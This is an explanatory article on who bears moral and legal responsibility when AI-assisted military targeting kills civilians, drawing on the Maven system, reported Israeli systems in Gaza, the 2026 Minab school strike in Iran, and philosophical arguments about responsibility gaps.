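# Responsibility for lethal decisions that rely on AI-generated assessments

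## How an AI assessment enters a decision to kill, and what responsibility means

Military ethics and international law both address responsibility for lethal decisions that rely on AI-generated assessments. In these cases, a person orders an attack after software has helped to find, identify or rank the target. The main question is who should answer when such an attack kills the wrong people. The software, called an AI decision support system, uses AI to analyse data and give people assessments, rankings or recommendations, but leaves the decision to them.

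Armed forces used computers in targeting long before AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed by a fixed formula, so the same input always yields the same output. Newer systems extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and people often struggle to follow how they get from input to output. A well-documented example is the Maven Smart System, a US military targeting platform that grew out of a Pentagon project founded in 2017 and runs on software from the data company Palantir. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS that draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new targeting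 doctrine that opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which cites documents seen by Bloomberg.

### The decision chain

A strike comes at the end of a decision chain, the sequence of people and systems whose outputs lead to it. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, divide the work into four phases: setting objectives, identifying targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result, though they note that doctrines differ and the phases often overlap. Dividing the chain into eight stages shows more clearly where software does the work and where people do. The stages are data collection, detection, identification, target nomination, legal and collateral-damage review, approval, strike, and assessment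 afterwards.

The data come from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted communications and standing databases of known sites. People choose where to point the sensors, and they keep the databases up to date. Software merges the feeds, many in incompatible formats, into a single map. The Maven installation at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, recalled that before such tools, analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

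At the detection stage, computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a box around anything that resembles an object of interest, such as a vehicle or launcher. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Armed forces want this software because of the volume of imagery. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. For the same reason, nobody may ever look at the objects the software doesn't flag.

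Identification is the step from "a truck" to "an enemy truck", or from "a man with a phone" to "a fighter". Software checks the object or person against databases, call records, social contacts and past movements, and may express the result as a score. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by a group that monitors civilian harm, follows an invented man. A system rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy army at seven out of ten, the threshold for classing him as a member. The analyst must review the evidence in three minutes, cannot read the language of the man's posts, skips part of the file and confirms the rating. The story is fiction written to make an argument, though Airwars maintains that advanced militaries already use the technology it describes.

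A target nomination puts a person, object or place forward for attack. Defense One (2026) described how Maven generates potential targets by cross-referencing open sources with closed ones, such as the military databases of the US Defense Intelligence Agency. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that commanders can ask for lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and have the software rank them by strategic importance. People still validate the entries, a task that predates the software. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) described a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets correctly, which warns of strategic damage when staff fail to take due care.

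The nomination then goes to review. Specialists estimate how many civilians the attack would harm, and a military lawyer advises on whether it would be lawful. Software has a smaller role in review so far, but Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use AI to improve collateral-damage estimates. They also mention a US company that has advertised a chatbot, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition.

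Lawyers judge an attack by three basic rules. Distinction permits attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) contains all three rules, chiefly in Articles 48, 51, 52 and 57, and states outside the treaty, including the United States, accept the core of them as customary law. Lawyers apply the rules to what the attacker expected and could feasibly have checked at the time. A strike that kills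 only civilians may therefore be lawful, and whether it is depends heavily on the quality of the information that came before it.

At approval, a person with the necessary authority, the approver, turns the nomination into an order. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target that the software has detected, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and gives the order on the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people matched the performance of a celebrated Iraq war targeting cell that had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the platform can speed up decisions with no loss of rigour or judgement. The exercise results show the speed but don't include how many of the targets were correct. Blanchard and Bruun regard speed itself as a source of risk, since it leaves people less time to examine the software's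 output.

A crew carries out the strike, often on coordinates alone. In the assessment that follows, software compares images from before and after the strike and goes through damage reports, while people judge whether the attack achieved its aim and whether to repeat it. Armed forces have traditionally put far more effort into measuring effects on the enemy than on civilians, so a misidentification can go unnoticed at this last stage too.

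### The border with autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the United States, uses this idea of selection. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the US military calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

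The important difference for responsibility is what the human decides. People who deploy an autonomous weapon decide in advance and in general terms, for example on a type of target, and the weapon applies that decision to whatever it encounters. With a decision support system, someone decides whether to attack a particular building or man. Blanchard and Bruun conclude from this that a false identification by an autonomous weapon leads straight to an attack unless something stops it, whereas one by a decision support system does harm only if a person believes it and acts on it.

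In practice, the same weapon can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on its settings or on policy. The Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires by itself. The drone maker Anduril sells the Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision. Just Security observes that a potentially autonomous weapon therefore works as a semi-autonomous one.

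Automation can also take over the steps after a person approves a target. According to Rozouvan in *Special Report*, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that the company's platform can then connect sensor to weapon automatically, so that a pilot would only have to confirm by releasing the missile. The whole chain then depends on one human decision. If the approver makes it without thinking, because of time pressure or automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking), the system becomes what Blanchard and Bruun call a de facto autonomous weapon. Nadibaidze and colleagues raise a related concern about the term "decision support". They use it because it is the common term, but warn that it presumes the software improves human judgement, which it may not.

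CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the software which fuses sensor data, assigns targets and directs weapons should itself count as an autonomous weapon system once it can select and engage targets without an operator, regardless of which aircraft or missile carries out the strike. The proposal followed a June 2026 presidential memorandum that ordered an update of the US directive within 90 days. The proposed definition would not cover a system that needs a person to click to approve each recommendation, even if that person never refused one.

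In November 2026 the states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. They put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The mandate does not address software that only advises.

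### A hypothetical strike

An invented case is useful here because its facts can stay fixed while the arguments change, whereas real cases, such as those from Gaza and Iran, involve disputed facts and secret files.

Suppose an army keeps a database of enemy sites. Five years ago a database keeper recorded a two-storey building as a militia's signals post. A year later the militia left and a clinic moved in, but nobody reviewed the entry. The database holds the date of the last review, but the developer of the army's targeting software designed a summary screen that shows only the type of site, its coordinates and a confidence score. A user who wants the date has to open the full record.

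During an offensive, the software matches the entry with fresh drone video of vans coming and going, and places the building near the top of its list. An analyst with five minutes for each nomination checks that the coordinates match the building in the video and forwards the nomination. A lawyer receives a file that describes a signals post and estimates few casualties, and advises that the attack would be lawful. The commander approves the attack, a launch crew fires at the coordinates, and fourteen patients and staff die.

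The five checks on this target gave little more assurance than one would have, because they all relied on the same old record. To the commander the target looked well checked, since the database entry, video match, analyst, casualty estimate and lawyer all agreed. But the casualty estimate was low because the software had calculated it for a signals post, and the analyst had confirmed the building's location but not its use.

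### Senses of responsibility

Calling someone "responsible" for the fourteen deaths can mean several things, and people who seem to disagree about the strike may be using the word in different senses.

Causal responsibility is the most minimal kind. It means only having contributed to the outcome, as the keeper, the developer and everyone after them did, along with the software and the drivers of the vans. That alone does not justify criticism. Role responsibility concerns the duties of a post. The keeper's job includes reviewing entries, for example, and the lawyer's includes questioning a file that contains little evidence. These duties exist before anything goes wrong, and someone can fail in them even when no harm results.

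Moral blame is a judgement that a person deserves criticism for what they did or neglected. Answerability is weaker, and means that others may fairly demand the person's reasons. The commander owes the families of those killed an explanation of why the attack went ahead, and a good enough explanation may leave no blame. Legal liability means facing a consequence, such as punishment or a duty to pay compensation, when conditions set by law are met. It does not always coincide with blame. A state may have to pay for a strike in which no official behaved badly, and someone whose carelessness deserves blame may have committed no crime.

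Accountability, as the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it, is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A court martial or a parliamentary committee with real powers can be such a forum. A commander who owes an explanation to the families of those killed is answerable to them even if they cannot compel one, but is accountable in Bovens' sense only if a forum can.

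### Control, knowledge and the two gaps

Philosophers usually make blame depend on two conditions, which go back to Aristotle on voluntary action in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. The control condition requires that the person acted without compulsion and could have affected the outcome by acting differently. The knowledge condition requires that they knew what they were doing, or would have known had they taken the care one could fairly expect of them. Nobody in the hypothetical chain knew that the building was a clinic, so blame here depends mostly on whether they would have known had they taken that care.

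| Person | What they controlled | What they knew or could have found out |
|---|---|---|
| Database keeper | Whether the entry got a review | That old entries go wrong, but not that this one would lead to a strike |
| Developer | What the summary screen displayed | That busy users rely on summaries, but nothing about this building |
| Analyst | Whether to forward the nomination | The date of the record, by opening it |
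| Lawyer | The advice to the commander | The age of the evidence, by asking for it |
| Commander | Whether the attack went ahead | The same, but with two subordinates' clearance in hand |
| Launch crew | Whether to fire | Coordinates, and little else |

People near the end of the chain had the most control over the attack, but the knowledge that would have prevented it lay with people near the beginning, who could neither order the strike nor foresee it. This is a version of the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

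A responsibility gap occurs when someone ought to be responsible for a harm, but no one meets the conditions for responsibility. Suppose investigators obtain every log, interview all six people, and find that each took reasonable care. The keeper had a sensible schedule of reviews, the screen had passed its tests, and five minutes was normally enough. If it still seems that someone ought to be responsible for the deaths, but no one meets the conditions, there is a gap. If an earthquake had destroyed the clinic, no one would be to blame either, but there would be no gap because no one ought to be responsible.

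An accountability gap is different in that someone may well be responsible, but no body establishes this or makes them answer for it. Suppose that the analyst had seen the date and ignored it, and that the army then deleted the logs, classified them, or never opened an inquiry. The analyst meets both conditions for blame but is never held to account. AI can make this failure more likely even when there is an inquiry. Blanchard and Bruun expect decision support systems to make it harder to trace how an output was produced, and this difficulty may begin long before anyone considers firing.

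The two gaps look the same from outside, because either way fourteen people are dead and no one has answered for it, but they need different remedies. Better logs and an independent investigator could close an accountability gap, but in a true responsibility gap they would only confirm that nobody was responsible. As long as the records stay closed, an army can present an accountability gap as a responsibility gap by saying that the system was too complex for anyone to be at fault.

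## Two cases: target lists in Gaza and the school strike in Minab

Cases from two recent wars resemble the invented clinic strike. In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers described approving people as targets from a machine-generated list within seconds. In Iran, an American missile destroyed a primary school that US targeting data still listed as a military site. The evidence from Gaza mostly concerns how a system worked across thousands of target nominations, while enough is known about the strike in Iran to give a fairly detailed account of it.

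### Lavender and the Gospel

Reports from Gaza describe two Israeli decision support systems. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures for attack, and Lavender rates people. The Israeli military has spoken openly about the Gospel, and said on its website in November 2023 that the system produced targets at a fast pace. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, told the Israeli news site Ynet in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the war of May 2021 a new system had produced 100 a day.

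Much of what the public knows about Lavender comes from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, which +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published in April 2024. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets. Speaking anonymously, they said that the system learned the characteristics of known militants, searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for people who resembled them, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100.

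In the first weeks of the war, the list reportedly held as many as 37,000 suspected militants. Its length depended on the score at which the army treated someone as a target, and the sources said that the army changed this threshold. When commanders wanted more targets, the army could add them by lowering it.

The army reportedly approved wide use of the list about two weeks into the war, after staff checked several hundred names by hand for links to Hamas and found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of them. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it had no such link. The real number could be higher or lower, because the error rate would change with the threshold. A link to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target, since Hamas ran Gaza's civil administration as well as an armed force, and people who work for a civil administration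 are normally civilians. One source said that the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers. Others described false matches with militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people who had acquired a militant's old phone.

One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each of dozens of targets a day, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. The sources said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence behind a score. They also said that the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant, and that another program alerted them when a marked man entered his family home. People set both policies, which would have led to many civilian deaths even if the list had contained no errors, so Lavender's error rate can account for only part of the harm that the officers described.

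The Israeli military replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. The reply contradicts the officers on what Lavender does, but not necessarily on how people used it, since officers could spend 20 seconds on a target despite a rule requiring independent examination.

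Other evidence supports parts of the officers' account. In a recorded talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, months before the war, a commander in Israel's signals intelligence unit described a machine-learning tool that started from known Hamas members and looked for others like them. The commander stressed that people made the final decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. This closely matches what Abraham's sources said about strikes on junior militants. But the 90 per cent figure and the 20 seconds still rest on anonymous testimony. The army has not released the sample check or its file on any strike against a person Lavender had marked, so outsiders can't tell which deaths followed from a wrong score.

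### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose the weapons, Arms Control Association reported. By then Maven included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, which was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. A language model produces text in response to text, so a user can ask it in ordinary language to summarise intelligence reports or draw up a list.

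The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by several American newspapers, reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces reportedly attacked more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but the similar totals don't show that the two lists were the same. For the days that followed, one figure, attributed to a sworn Pentagon declaration, is 2,000 targets in 96 hours. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal counted more than 3,000 in the first days and warned that the mechanisms for human review of lethal decisions were underfunded.

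A thousand targets in a day is roughly one every minute and a half. This is the pace of the attacks and doesn't show how long reviewers spent on each target, because US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had reviewed targets before it began. Nobody has published the review times. It is also unclear what "suggested" means in these reports. A program might find a new target in fresh imagery, or it might retrieve and rank a site that had been in a military database for decades. In the second case, the software adds speed and an order of priority, but any mistake in the database entry was already there.

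### The strike, from database to launch

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. Human Rights Watch (2026) placed it on the inner edge of a compound belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the branch of Iran's armed forces that answers to the country's supreme leader. The fullest account of the day is an Associated Press reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. The school's staff decided to send the children home and called their parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country would close. Some children had already left when several munitions hit the compound, striking at least five buildings. The school collapsed with pupils still inside, waiting to be picked up.

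The attack traces back to an outdated database entry. The school building had once been part of the base. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 that show the two as one compound, and images from 2016 that show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. According to The Decoder, US records still classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and staff reviewed it several times without anyone updating the database.

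That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. The Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy was also a low priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. That may help explain why this entry went uncorrected, but inattention can't be the whole explanation, because one analyst had noticed the change.

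In 2019 that analyst recorded changes at the site in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the information never reached the commanders. The Decoder takes this account from the Los Angeles Times, which also found at least two intelligence databases that nobody had ever connected to the official one. A US official similarly told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but that word did not spread sufficiently among the agencies and staffs involved, and the people who developed targets did not know. Someone at Central Command who opened the entry for Minab would therefore not have found the 2019 note, whereas the analyst in the clinic example could have found the date of the record by opening it.

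They might still have had reason to doubt the entry. The New York Times reported that intelligence officers are supposed to check the agency's older data against newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The imagery behind this target was reportedly seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence had gone up, and a careful look at it might have raised questions about the building.

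The most serious allegation is that officials bypassed warnings they had apparently seen. In July 2026 three sources told CNN, whose report The New Arab relays, that the military's target-development platform contained alerts telling users to re-verify outdated intelligence, that officials repeatedly bypassed these for the sake of "expediency", and that this contributed directly to the strike. The sources did not publicly identify the officials, and The New Arab does not say whether the platform was Maven. If their account is accurate, the software gave a correct warning at this link and people overrode it. It would also be much harder to argue that nobody could have known, because the alerts said that the information needed checking, even though they did not identify the building as a school.

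American doctrine also has an optional check called target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a nomination. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for attacks on the first day of a new campaign. It remains unclear whether anyone vetted this target.

According to a New York Times report summarised in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), officers at Central Command used the agency's outdated data to create coordinates for the strike. It is less certain what they believed they were targeting. Some officials spoke of a naval base, but others told the Washington Post that the military had thought this building was an arms depot. In the Post's report, as carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike recalled "some confusion on why it was on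 the target list". Israeli officials said that the Americans had not discussed or cross-checked the target with them. Under US doctrine a commander decides whether to strike a target, but the public doesn't know who approved this strike or what was in the file that person had.

The weapon was a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, according to the military's preliminary findings reported by The New York Times. Experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council agreed, and added in September 2026 that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the experts ruled out both a stray missile and accidental damage from an attack on the base next door. This is compatible with the account of stale data, in which the missile hit the building its operators had targeted, but people were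 mistaken about what the building was. The experts also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks.

### The number of dead

Nobody has published a complete official list of names, and the totals differ. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) gives the Iranian authorities' figure of 168 deaths. On 3 March the judiciary's news agency said that the dead included at least 110 schoolchildren, 26 teachers and four parents, but it counted 66 boys and 54 girls, which makes 120 children. Four days later the authorities published pictures of 119 children.

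The New Arab and KEYT, a Californian broadcaster that carried CNN's report, cite Iranian state media for a different count of 168 children and 14 adults. That adds up to 182 dead, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier breakdown. Somebody may have mistaken the original total for the number of children.

Airwars spent months identifying the dead from open sources. It named 157 of them, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at 157 to 168. This is the best-documented count because it identifies victims individually.

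American sources give death tolls across the whole range. ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) gives more than 165, the Arms Control Association over 170, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) published in October, members of Congress put the toll at 175 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian authorities had given The New York Times a figure of at least 175. The UN experts' figure of at least 178 is not comparable with the others because it includes deaths from a second strike that day, in the city of Lamerd.

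### Explanations for the error

Within days, people suspected that AI was to blame, partly because of the publicity about Claude. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign rejected that idea and held people responsible. Officials who described the preliminary investigation likewise pointed to outdated information. The dates support their account of where the error began, since the building became a school, the database entry became outdated and the analyst wrote the note before Claude existed.

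But the origin of the error does not show how it led to the strike. Software may have placed the building on the list for the first day, raised its priority, or displayed the entry without making its age obvious. It may also have played no part in this target. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. TRT World quoted Craig Jones, a political geographer at Newcastle University, who said in March that one could not rule out that AI had failed to recognise the school and had identified it as a military target. Jones was describing a possibility, without evidence that it had happened. Human Rights Watch asked Congress to look into the role of AI and automated systems in choosing targets.

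Others accept that people made the error but object to treating it as innocent. Sarah Yager, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch, said that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had a duty to take all feasible precautions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a moribund career field, which had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled struggling to fill targeting posts as early as 2017.

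Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, blamed the Trump administration's cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. He said the cuts had stopped the centre's work on updating the lists of hospitals, schools and other sites that US forces must not attack. According to the October letter from members of Congress, the centre had shrunk from more than thirty people to seven, and Central Command's own team for the task from more than ten to one full-time post. It is uncertain whether a larger staff would have caught this entry, because Bryant said the lists were already out of date before the cuts.

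Some targeting specialists see the case as a reason to use more AI. They told the Los Angeles Times that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could flag a site like this one for a person to examine. That would address the unconnected databases but do less about the bypassed warnings, because users who dismiss one alert for lack of time can dismiss another.

### The unpublished investigation

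The military seems to have understood the main facts quickly. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. Central Command appointed an investigating officer from outside its own chain of command and promised Congress the results. By 11 March newspapers had reported the preliminary finding that the US was responsible. KEYT reported that Central Command received the investigator's findings in April. In the same report, an official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end".

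The Pentagon did not release the report on the school strike over the summer. In June senators tried to block Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed it over. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported another demand on 13 July. Hegseth promised to publish the report when the time was right, while President Trump said of the attack, "I don't think it was us." The October letter set a deadline of the 26th for answers. A week after the letter, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to withhold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. By early December there was no sign that it had been published.

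For now, Minab is at least an accountability gap. Investigators have had the files for months, and people inside the military have described specific failures to reporters, but no public body has established who was responsible for them. In the table, "known" covers physical evidence and on-the-record statements, and "reported" covers leaks and anonymous sources.

| Link | Known | Reported | Unknown or unconfirmed |
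|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | A fence separated the school from the base by 2016 | The entry still described a naval facility, despite several reviews (The Decoder) | Who reviewed it last, and what they looked at |
| Analyst's note | No official account published | An analyst recorded the change in 2019, in a tool with no link to the target database | Who else read the note, and whether anyone tried to pass it on |
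| Target nomination | US forces used Maven to identify and prioritise targets in the campaign | Officers built the coordinates from outdated data (Human Rights Watch) | Whether Maven or Claude nominated or ranked this building |
| Warnings and vetting | Vetting is optional under US doctrine | Officials bypassed alerts to re-verify old intelligence (The New Arab) | Who bypassed them, and whether anyone vetted this target |
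| Approval | Doctrine gives the decision to a commander | Officials took the building for an arms depot (The Philadelphia Inquirer) | Who approved the strike, and what the file contained |
| Launch | A strike destroyed the school on the morning of 28 February; UN experts concluded that the building was the intended target | The preliminary US inquiry found that an American Tomahawk hit it | How many munitions hit the school, and what the launch crew knew |
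| Investigation | Central Command opened an inquiry under an outside officer | The findings reached Central Command in April (KEYT) | What the full report concludes, and whether anyone has faced discipline |

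## The view that no one can fairly be held responsible

Even if the Pentagon published everything it knows about Minab, readers might conclude that each person involved had a fair excuse and that no one was to blame. Some philosophers expect such responsibility gaps to become common as people hand more judgements to machines that learn. Others doubt that the gaps exist, that they are a new moral problem, or that they cannot be closed.

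### Machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, applies the usual conditions for responsibility, knowledge and control, to ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and takes over responsibility from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is solely responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

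This arrangement fails when the machine changes its own behaviour in use. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at great cost to the business. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. Part of the difficulty is that engineers can test how a neural network behaves but can't read its numerical weights to find out what it has learned or missed. A system that learns by trial and error will also make mistakes as it learns. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

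Matthias also considers the remedy armies now rely on, a human expert who checks each output and takes responsibility for it. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in regions without an experienced pathologist. He argues that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis. This argument is less convincing for targeting, where software can search far more imagery than any staff could view and people check only the places it flags. But those people need time and independent evidence. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its operator or works too fast to follow, and an analyst with five minutes and a summary screen is close to that position.

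### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made the best-known argument of this kind about war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular.
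2. The programmers are not responsible, because a weapon that learns from experience makes choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine which targets it chose.
4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for something we could punish, and a machine cannot suffer in the way that punishment requires.
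5. No one else is a plausible candidate.
6. Therefore no one is responsible for these deaths, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to answer for what they do. He accepts that any war will include accidents for which no one is responsible, but he objects to a weapon that typically leaves no one responsible.

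The premise about the commander is much weaker when a person approves each strike. The commander in the clinic example could have refused to give the order. The premise about programmers is also weaker, because the developer who left the review date off the summary screen made an ordinary design choice that no learning process altered. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes the premise about the machine, but that dispute matters little here because there are people to consider first.

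Sparrow thought human approval would avoid the problem "in the short-to-medium term", but he expected armies to abandon it eventually because combat would become too fast for people and enemies would attack the communication links. He also noted that a version of the problem remains even if people still make the final decision. In his example, a fighter pilot's display uses AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. Sparrow asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible for firing if the label is wrong. The pilot had control, so the answer depends on what the pilot could have known.

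### The argument from opacity

If nobody can follow how the software reached its recommendation, even a careful approver cannot find a flaw in the reasoning. The approver's ignorance then seems to be a good excuse, and the developers may have an equally good one, since they knew nothing about the particular target.

Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion article about the war on Iran, applies this argument to decision support. It says that officers ratify a recommendation "whose premises they cannot inspect". It points out that the law assumes an attacker can state the facts behind the belief that a target was military. It adds that an error may enter while developers are training a model, years before anyone dies.

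But the approver can check whether the software identified a target correctly without knowing why it recommended that target. A commander who doesn't know how a model ranks buildings can still ask for recent imagery or ask when someone last reviewed the target's entry. The failures reported at Minab were ordinary ones involving records and alerts that people could read.

Opacity is a better excuse when the score is the main evidence, as it reportedly was with Lavender. A photograph may show that a building is a clinic, but it rarely shows whether a man belongs to an armed group. An officer could read all the raw intelligence on him and still be unable to confirm or refute a score that combines many weak signals.

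Even so, the officer may know how often such scores are wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for consciously deploying an unpredictable system that goes on to kill innocent people. The commander would be at fault for relying on the system at all, even if the particular error was impossible to detect. This reply fails if the army has told the officer that the scores are reliable, or has never measured their reliability.

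### Several gaps in one strike

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also object to treating the responsibility gap as one problem with one cause. They distinguish four gaps and trace them to organisations, laws and professional habits as well as software.

The first, the culpability gap, is the responsibility gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. It would exist in the clinic case only if all six people had a legitimate excuse. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can routinely escape blame will have less reason to be careful. They also note that bureaucracies produced such gaps long before machine learning, through the problem of many hands.

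A moral accountability gap arises when people can no longer explain their actions to one another. One example is a doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that came from software. The commander in the clinic case could tell the families that the building was high on a list and that two subordinates had cleared it, but might be unable to say why it was ranked so high. This gap could exist even if the commander were plainly to blame.

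AI can also weaken public accountability, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci define as Bovens does. It moves discretion from officials to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies and rarely face public questions. A parliamentary committee might summon the commander who approved the strike on the clinic, even though it most needs to examine a contractor's choice of what to show on a screen. The contractor could refuse to discuss the design because it is a trade secret.

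The last of the four, the active responsibility gap, exists before anyone comes to harm, when people do not recognise their duty to prevent harm or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know the law but use a new AI weapon illegally, because they have too little training or cannot resist pressure from superiors. In the clinic chain, the keeper may think of the job as record-keeping, and the developer may think only about making the screen easy to read. This gap can also produce a culpability gap, because an inquiry may later find that no one neglected a duty if nobody considered it theirs to ask how old the evidence was.

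Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that as robots cause more harm, people will want to punish someone, but often neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it. He cites psychological evidence that people who suffer harm look for a culpable wrongdoer, and that they punish according to desert more than deterrence. Strict liability, which requires payment without proof of fault, or a public insurance fund could compensate the victims but would not satisfy the wish for retribution. Danaher warns that the public may then pick a scapegoat or lose trust in the law.

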